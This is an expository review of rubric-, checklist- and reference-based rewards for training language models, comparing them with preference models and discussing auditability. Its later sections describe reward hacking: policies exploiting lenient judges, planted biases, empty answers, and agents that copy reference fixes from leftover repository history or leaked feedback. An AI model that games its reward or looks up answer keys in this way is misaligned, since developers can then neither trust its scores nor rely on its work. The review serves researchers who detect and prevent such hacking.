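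Expert time is expensive, so most training rubrics come from language models. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini read reference answers and write an average of 7.5 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. *CDRRM* (2026) instead derives criteria from the chosen and rejected answers in preference data, so its rubrics may reflect the annotators' quirks, though in a form that people can read. Some methods also revise rubrics during training. According to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, generated rubrics often miss requirements, merge separate qualities, reward the opposite of what they should, or count the same thing twice.

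The weights can come from data too. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits them to rankings of answers, which gives a preference model whose score is a weighted sum of rubric features. In tests with Gemma and Qwen, its rankings agreed with those of neural reward models about as well as the neural models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS.

Written criteria predate this work. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a language model compare answers according to a short list of general principles, and DeepMind's Sparrow used written rules for dialogue. Both projects then trained neural reward models on the resulting judgements, so people could read the principles but not how the reward was computed. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) used rules more directly in the reward by having a language model grade short statements about how an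 answer refuses or complies. The main change in 2025 was writing new criteria for every prompt.

### Turning an example into a list

A reference output shows how much space each point deserves, what order suits the reader and what tone fits the question. A list of separate requirements loses most of this unless someone writes it down. It also misses faults that nobody anticipated. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does so but places Paris in Asia gets full marks. To fix this, the paper uses one model to write bad answers that pass the rubric and another to add criteria that catch them. This raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1%, averaged over nine test sets.

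A rubric can also contain more than the reference answer does. For one science prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the whole reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only the first of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that answer. Another, worth 4 of the 24 available points, requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word in the prompt that is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". An answer that questioned the word could lose those points.

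### Rubrics against a judge with the reference

A rubric made from a reference could still be a better target than the reference itself. To test this, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluated it on 1,000 others. All the methods in the table except SFT used GRPO with an LLM judge.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
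| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |

Turning the reference into a rubric added 4.2 points. The paper also says that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the judge with a reference, but that lead is only 0.3 points. Seemingly identical setups score 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another, so differences of about a point, including the model-written rubrics' lead over the human ones, probably mean little.

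HealthBench also favours rubric training because it grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A separate experiment used GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions that can be graded without a rubric. Rubric training beat training with the judge alone by up to 7% in relative terms, but had only a small advantage over training with a judge that saw a reference answer.

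When judges picked the better of two answers, seeing a rubric helped the weaker judges most, as seeing a reference did. The paper also reports that rubrics make training less dependent on the size of the judge, but the evidence is slight. The trained models' scores varied by 2.9 points across judges with rubrics and by 3.4 points without them.

### Checklists against preference models

Gunjal and colleagues did not train against a learned preference model, but Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had small models write answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then read these answers, wrote yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

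The same large model graded each new answer 25 times on every checklist question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the grades. If a program could settle the question, such as whether a word appears in the text, the program's result counted for half the score. In early runs, some trained models wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

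They used the scores to choose between paired answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained the model with DPO on the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion. For comparison, they let two preference models choose the pairs. The Arena-Hard scores below correct for style, and the AlpacaEval scores correct for length.

| Source of the choices | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
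|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The title of Viswanathan and colleagues' paper overstates their results. Checklists did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether an answer obeys explicit requirements, but the Skywork preference model did better on the two benchmarks of general requests. This is roughly what one would expect, because a checklist drawn from an instruction covers what the user spelled out, while a preference model also scores qualities the user left unstated. Checklists were the only method to improve on the starting model on every benchmark, but they were much worse than Skywork at picking the safer of two answers (71.4%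 correct, against 93.0%). Viswanathan and colleagues caution that their method is not a substitute for safety training.

A readable check can still be wrong. In one example, a model asked to translate a greeting into Spanish produced garbled text in several scripts. A program that tested whether the text was Spanish gave it 100. The judge also gave it 100 without a checklist, but 0 with one.

### Rubrics at scale

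*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. A language model first writes criteria from the prompt, a sample answer and a set of guidelines for good rubrics. The method then merges criteria from several models. Finally, it compares two excellent answers and uses their differences to add harder criteria, so that strong models don't all get full marks. The three steps raised a trained model's HealthBench score from 60.9 with simple generation to 63.8, then 65.0, then 66.2.

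One experiment kept the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only the rubrics. The HealthBench score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.7 to 62.1, so the text of a rubric has a large effect on the result, at least on a test that grades by rubric. After fine-tuning on selected answers and then reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, however, it scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7, so the HealthBench result doesn't show that the two models have equal knowledge.

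Training with negative criteria produced a lower HealthBench score (63.2) than training with positive criteria alone (66.2). Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the judge's poor accuracy when grading negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing pitfall criteria made no difference, and suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Developers may therefore drop negative criteria, even though these state most plainly which behaviour is unacceptable.

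### The closest comparison with a preference model

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the year's most direct test. The team at Alibaba trained an in-house 235-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the reward. One run used a preference model, another scored each answer separately under written principles, and a third compared answers in pairs.

In the pairwise version, a judge notes how two answers differ and writes weighted criteria for those differences, following a fixed guideline called a meta-rubric. It then scores each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. If a criterion of weight 3 gets +1 and one of weight 1 gets −2, the result is (3 − 2)/4, or 0.25. To save time, the program compares each answer with only one answer, picked at random from its group.

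| Benchmark | Preference model | Rubric, one answer at a time | Rubric, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Most of the advantage comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. Without it, the averages are 74.6 for the preference model, 74.4 for rubrics applied to one answer at a time and 75.6 for rubrics applied to pairs. Jia and colleagues tested only one policy and don't name the preference model, so a stronger one might have closed the gap. Still, these results suggest that developers lose little performance by switching to rubrics, as does the small-model comparison by Jiang and colleagues, where a preference model led a rubric judge by half a point. The drawback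 is the computing required, since the judge occupied 128 high-end chips and scoring took 45% of each training step.

The pairwise version is also harder to audit in advance. People can read and edit the meta-rubric before training, but the criteria for a prompt don't exist until the policy has answered it. The team also used comparisons to refine the meta-rubric, searching for edits that improved agreement with about 2,000 human choices.

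### What developers report

Several companies now describe training with rubrics, though often on other companies' open models. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, published both of their rubric sets. Viswanathan did the checklist research at Apple, and the team announced plans to release its checklists. Li, Zhao and colleagues, several of them at the carmaker Li Auto, cite the technical reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and on DeepSeek-V3.2 in support of rubric-based evaluation. They also list Baichuan-M2, a medical model, among those trained with rubrics.

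Two companies report training their own models with rubrics. The Alibaba team published its meta-rubric, fixed checks and evaluation scripts, but the model it trained is in-house. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, describes training Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, to build small web applications. People wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. An application with invalid format or code gets 0, and one that would fail when run gets 0.1. The rest start at 1 and lose points for each unmet requirement, depending on the requirement's importance and the severity of the failure. Training with this reward raised the pass rate on one benchmark by 14.4 percentage points, to 41.25%.

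The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a complement to answer keys, because they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. None of these publications sets out the full training target of a leading closed model, so although outsiders can study rubric training in detail, they can't use this literature to check the assistants that most people use.

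### What an auditor gains

The clearest gain is that people can trace how an answer got its score. When a program adds up the points, an auditor can see that answer D lost its points for the missing explanation and warning, and a doctor can say whether that was fair. The Ant Group system also links each failed requirement to the lines of code that probably caused it. People can also check each of the judge's verdicts. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared human and model verdicts on 940 criteria. Agreement was moderate for a 7-billion-parameter judge (kappa of 0.58) and clearly better for judges with 30 billion or more parameters (0.74 to 0.80).

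A rubric can require an explanation, but the judge still decides how much explanation is enough. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. The HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, and the untrained model scored 0.257. Switching from the worst judge to the best therefore raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did. The choice of judge also affected answer length. In a test on 1,000 of the prompts, 16% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been the judge, compared with 97% for gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics were identical, so no one could have predicted this difference by reading them. Rubric training does not always lengthen answers, and *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with expert-edited criteria in which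 they became a third shorter.

The judges in that study gave a single overall rating, which leaves them more freedom than separate verdicts do. Using several judges can expose some of the ambiguity. Averaging two judges' ratings did not beat using the better judge alone, but excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. An auditor looking for vague criteria could start with those answers.

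Even separate verdicts lose information when a program adds them up. Answers C and D both earned 9 points, although one lacked the calculation and the other lacked the explanation and the warning. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates an answer's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts. *LexReward* (2026) builds preference pairs from rubric scores for legal answers and trains reward models on those pairs, partly to break ties. Both approaches make finer distinctions, but an auditor can no longer work out the score by adding up points, and *LexReward* again relies on an opaque network.

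Rubric datasets are also hard to review in full. RubricHub has some 30,000 medical prompts with more than 30 criteria each, or about 900,000 criteria in medicine alone. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many criteria in rubric datasets are generic phrases such as "well-organized". These are quick to review, but a policy that finds a shortcut for satisfying one can use it on many prompts. Rubric-trained policies do exploit weaknesses in rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for instance, answers covered more requirements but became less appropriate.

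Editing a rubric's weights may affect training less than an auditor expects. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to the bicarbonate question. All four meet the three positive criteria, but one omits the warning. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.93, which give advantages of +0.58 for each of the first three answers and −1.73 for the last. The warning criterion has the smallest weight in the rubric, but it determines the whole update because the answers score the same on the other criteria. Changing its weight from −1 to −5 would leave all four advantages unchanged.

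Weights matter when each answer does better on a different criterion, as with C and D. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the importance categories didn't lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Adding or rewriting a criterion is often a stronger correction than changing weights, since it can separate answers that the old rubric scored the same. An auditor can test an edit before training by rescoring a few groups of stored answers and checking whether their ranking or the gaps between their scores change.

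## How reward hacking differs between the targets

Auditors can read a rubric or a reference output and correct the faults they notice, but a policy can still exploit the ones they miss. These targets would clearly be safer than preference models if policies exploited them less. They would still be useful if policies exploited them just as much, as long as overseers could notice the exploitation sooner and fix the target. The evidence from 2025 and 2026, most of which concerns rubrics, better supports the claim that overseers can notice and fix exploitation sooner than the claim that policies exploit these targets less.

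### Counting false credits

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics but did not influence training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

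A rising reward can mean that the answers are improving or that the judge is making more mistakes in the policy's favour. To separate the two, the researchers saved the policy every 25 steps and looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The exploitation rate is calculated from the criteria that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. It is the share of their total weight that belongs to criteria all three panel members reject. For example, if the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is cautious because a credit does not count as exploitation if even one panel member supports it.

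Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under the weak judge in medicine, so using a larger policy did not prevent it.

The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so it did not reveal the decline in performance. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its earlier gain, although the paper's text reports a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

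The panel is also imperfect. Human experts labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a 100-point measure of agreement with those labels, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The labelled answers came from models that had not trained against any of the judges. The weak judge was only three to seven points worse than the panel on these answers, which makes the size of the gap after training more striking.

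Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept bad answers or reject good ones. Measured against the panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Training can reinforce a wrong credit, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on whether cited sources were relevant to a claim and supported it. Judges with similar accuracy scores differed substantially in leniency. Price was a poor guide to quality, since GPT-5-mini judged relevance better than Claude Opus 4.6 for less than a twentieth of the cost. The study did not train a policy on these verdicts, but its results suggest checking how often a judge accepts bad answers before choosing it.

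### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and used language models to describe and sort the reasons for them. The bicarbonate rubric can illustrate the three kinds:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. An answer might calculate the full requirement without explaining why only part of it should come first.
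- In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. It might credit a warning about overcorrection because the answer recommended a cautious dose.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. A passage about treating acidosis might earn the credit for recommending 150 milliequivalents.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Rubric writers could split compound criteria to prevent the first kind. Better instructions may not be enough, because the judges' prompt already told them to give credit only when an answer met every part of a criterion.

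This sort of diagnosis requires separate criteria. With preference models, Wang, Du and colleagues could itemise at most half of the score gains that reflected no real improvement.

### A stopping signal from the policy

Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then computed the average log-probability per token of these answers twice, once with the rubric in the instructions (ℓ_rubric) and once without it (ℓ_prompt). The "self-internalization gap" is the average difference:

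Δ = mean of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

If the tokens average −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak judges, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then stalled or reversed. Developers could therefore have used the gap to stop training at about the right time without consulting the panel.

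The measure works because a rubric is text that can be put in a prompt, unlike a preference model. But it compares the policy only with the rubric's criteria, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the policy trained on medical prompts under the strong judge with the model it started from. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

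| Quality, judged without a rubric | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The stronger judge reduced the damage. In a slightly different tally, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one. Even in the best of these runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

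To find an explanation, the researchers sorted 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts. They found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a specific statement, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a clear style. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or forbidden content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble, and a policy can satisfy more of the criteria that reward presence by writing more.

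The policy's answers changed accordingly, with their average length rising from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect did not rise with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. They ran each configuration only once and did not test the explanation directly by training on rubrics with a different balance.

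Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on prompts from HealthBench, whose rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on criteria that check for something's absence. The policy had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the better answers, and this check adds less support than it seems to.

The instructions for grading without a rubric also favoured the shorter answers. They based the factual correctness score on the number of false claims, which penalises a long answer even if its proportion of errors is no higher. They also said that a list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but graders with other instructions might have given the trained policy higher scores.

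These results make it look riskier to drop negative criteria, as Li, Zhao and colleagues did. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics with only positive weights, and an auditor could have counted the presence and absence criteria before training began. Finding a similar bias towards long answers in a preference model takes experiments on the model or a statistical analysis of its data.

### Criteria that reward the wrong answer

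A rubric can also state something false. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. An attacking model then read each rubric and tried to write an answer that would score well, whether or not it was honest. They counted the rubric as exploited if this answer made claims that the evidence did not support and scored at least as high as an honest answer.

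One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection. On one criterion, the rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36 for saying that the evidence gave no such probability.

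Across 150 questions, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics. On 45 especially difficult questions, it exploited at least 36% of every model's rubrics. It exploited none of the rubrics for those 45 questions that the researchers had based on a checked statement of what the evidence allowed, so good criteria were possible even for difficult questions.

The rates are uncertain because they depend on the model that judges whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics, three ways of setting up this check gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% on the same answers. The study also involved no training, and a policy might not find the exploits that a strong attacker found when given the rubric. Still, a person who read the ivermectin rubric could see the mistake and correct it quickly.

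### Planted biases

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

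Reward hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on whether the exploited feature already tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this tendency over the first 60 steps by dividing the odds of finding the feature in a good answer by the odds of finding it in a bad one. A ratio of 1 means no connection. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 on the two datasets, and hacking began after 478 and 460 steps. Blessings had a ratio of 1.02 on the health questions, and hacking began after 68 steps. Within each dataset, hacking began sooner for features with higher ratios, though there were only six runs.

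The policy rewarded for self-praise on health questions fell from 42.8 on HealthBench before training to 36.1 after. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. The damage might not show up in general benchmark scores. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise from the instruction data scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus.

Reading the rubrics would not have revealed the planted features, because none of them appeared there. The researchers built an agent that searched the training logs for changes between early and late answers, without access to the separate rubric score or the bonus. It located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Auditors could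 try the same approach with preference models, since training against them also produces prompts, answers and scores.

### Predicting the first loophole

Judges that see a reference answer have flaws of their own. Zhao and colleagues showed that some accept answers with no real content, but a policy will not necessarily exploit every such flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one it would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

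exposure = answers per step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose each step has 256 answers. If 4% contain only "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 60% of these, about 6.1 empty answers earn a reward per step. If 0.3% contain only a single bracket and the judge accepts 90% of these, about 0.7 earn a reward. The first pattern is therefore the greater danger, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

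The team trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems against seven judges. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first, while the pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. High accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent exploitation. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 98% balanced accuracy in all three runs and a judge with 93% in only one.

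Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy usually failed, because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of +2.65, but if it accepts six, each has only +0.58. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is therefore reinforced most when there are no good answers in the group. This is a drawback of training on the hardest prompts, which worked well for BLEU.

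The researchers had to fine-tune the policy to produce the patterns, which were otherwise so rare that no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and the policy exploited a different one each time. Exposure correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. Auditors would therefore need to sample the policy as well as test the judge, and repeat the check after every repair.

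### Changing the rubric during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues first showed how far a rubric score can drift from quality. They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test prompts every 20 steps. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Learned preference models show the same pattern when policies train against them for too long.

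Their remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every step, typically 30% to 50% of the criteria. Every answer to a prompt is scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Suppose one answer leads its group by six points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six criteria. With half the criteria removed, both keep three points of their lead on average, but the first keeps either all six or none, while the second usually keeps two to four. Training therefore rewards shortcuts aimed at one criterion less reliably than broad improvements. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains their results.

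Removing half the criteria raised the stronger model's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Across the three model sizes, the best setting for each field gained up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse (27.0% in medicine) than leaving the rubric unchanged.

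A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar meanings and removes them together. If a rubric states the same requirement twice, removing criteria independently at a rate of 50% removes both copies a quarter of the time, while removing them as a block does so half the time. Block Dropout further improved the scores in both fields and at every model size.

Dropout mostly slows the decline. In medicine, the best score during training was about the same with dropout (31.5%) as without it (31.2%). In science, the policy still lost 16 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping training at its peak would have helped more, but developers need an independent signal to identify the peak. Dropout also makes an answer's reward depend on the step at which the policy wrote it. An auditor can still reconstruct the score, because the program chooses the criteria from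 the prompt's identifier and the step number.

### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor*, by Yang and colleagues, describes an attack-and-repair method called RubricArmor that has several safeguards. A bad answer counts as a successful attack only if it gets full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect. The revised rubric must then give that answer a lower score, and a reviewing model must approve the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

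When a model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out the bad answers, the rubrics were 5.4 points less accurate at picking the better of two answers than with the full method. The best competing method was 3.1 points less accurate than the full method. The full method hardly lengthened the rubrics, so they remain practical to review.

The team also trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. A 3-billion-parameter policy scored 24.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with RubricArmor, compared with 18.2% with rubrics written in one step and 22.8% with the best rival. For a stronger policy, RubricArmor's advantage over one-step rubrics was only 0.7 points. Better final scores are indirect evidence about hacking, because the team did not report how the reward diverged from an independent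 measure of quality during training.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refines rubrics by comparing excellent answers. It shows mathematically that reward errors among the best answers do the most harm. Training with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model ideally scales an answer's probability in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is its reward. If β is 0.1 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the multiplier for an answer with reward 1 is e⁵, or about 148, times the multiplier for one with reward 0.5. Mistakenly ranking a flawed answer at the top therefore matters much more than misordering mediocre answers. In medicine, refining the rubrics this way raised the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%.

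### When the policy finds the answer

The policy may be able to copy a stored answer, a risk that a preference model does not create. Unlike a chatbot that writes a single reply, an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) can sometimes open the developers' files.

Most of the documented cases come from programming. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, developers take an old version of a public software project, give the policy a bug report, and run hidden tests on its repair. The repair that people made at the time is in effect the reference answer, and the policy can look it up if the developers leave the project's later history in place. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models doing this during both training and evaluation, and copying working code from leftover versions of the same project. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports agents using a newer release of the software as an answer key.

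Sometimes the training system gives the policy the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 of the model's training environments returned some form of the reference to it, most often in feedback, tool results or error messages. A policy may also remember answers from its original training. In a cricket-betting task, the policy won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by the market's odds, possibly because it knew the real results.

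Mahmoud and colleagues' measurements suggest how much a leaked rubric could raise a model's score. Before they trained it, their starting model scored 0.25 with the panel on medical prompts, and 0.75 when the rubric was in its instructions. Many criteria state facts that the answer needs.

Proofreading the references does not reveal that a policy copied an answer, because the copied answer may be correct. Auditors have to read the record of what the policy did. Most fixes limit what the policy can access. Developers removed old histories and spare copies, restricted the network, and limited feedback to scores and counts. The *MiMo-V2.6* team also had an agent search for leaks, closed the ones it found, and ran the search again.

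### The targets side by side

| Target | What policies exploit | How it shows | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | Credit for matching words, whatever the sentence means | Broken sentences or answers padded with keywords | Change the formula, add references, or combine the score with imitation |
| Judge with a reference | Empty or wrong answers that the judge accepts; references within the policy's reach | Answers without content; for leaks, the record of the policy's actions | Retrain the judge on empty answers, block known patterns, remove access to the reference |
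| Rubric | Lenient verdicts, missing criteria and false criteria | Credits that a stronger panel rejects; longer answers that graders without the rubric like less | Use a stronger judge, edit or add criteria, vary them during training, stop earlier |
| Preference model | Whatever the network happens to favour, such as confident detail | Reward that rises while an independent measure levels off, often for reasons nobody can name | Collect new pairs and retrain, or check a sample of answers during training |

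The table compares kinds of failure, not how often they happen. None of these studies trained the same policy on the same prompts against all four targets while tracking quality independently. Jia and colleagues came closest for rubrics and preference models, but they compared benchmark scores, not hacking. Figures from separate studies can't be compared directly, because the capture index for preference models and the exploitation rate for rubrics measure different things. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear whether rubrics reduce over-optimisation. For judges that see a reference, the most useful missing experiment is a small one that repeats Zhou's training runs but shows the judge the reference.

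## Biases and errors hidden in reference outputs

Even a policy that finds no loophole learns from whatever the references contain, including their writers' habits, opinions and mistakes. An auditor can look for these, though some become visible only across hundreds of answers. Even a careful reader would miss other influences. In experiments since 2025, language models have developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, and a nineteenth-century outlook after training on lists of birds.

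### Who wrote the references

People wrote 45.2% of the pool from which BLEUBERI drew its references, and language models wrote the rest. GPT-4o-mini wrote every reference in the RLVRR experiments, and Shi and colleagues also used a single model for theirs.

When one model writes all the references, its habits appear on every prompt and push the policy in the same direction, whereas the habits of many human writers differ and partly cancel out. These habits are also easy to miss, because a reader who sees the same cautious final line in every reference may take it for the normal way to end an answer.

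Evaluation can hide such habits too. Jiang and colleagues trained on references from one OpenAI model and graded the results with another. LLM judges sometimes favour text that resembles their own, as *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of research on judges. Part of RLVRR's lead over a preference model could therefore come from a style that the reference writer and the grader share.

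A reference's length also becomes part of the target. Suppose the reference is again "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1951", and an answer correctly adds "by six countries". Under the simplified BLEU that counts one- and two-word sequences, 8 of the answer's 11 words and 7 of its 10 pairs match, so it scores √(8/11 × 7/10) = 0.71. The copy with the wrong year scored 0.87. The three true words lower the score by 0.29, more than twice the 0.13 lost for a false date, only because the reference ends sooner.

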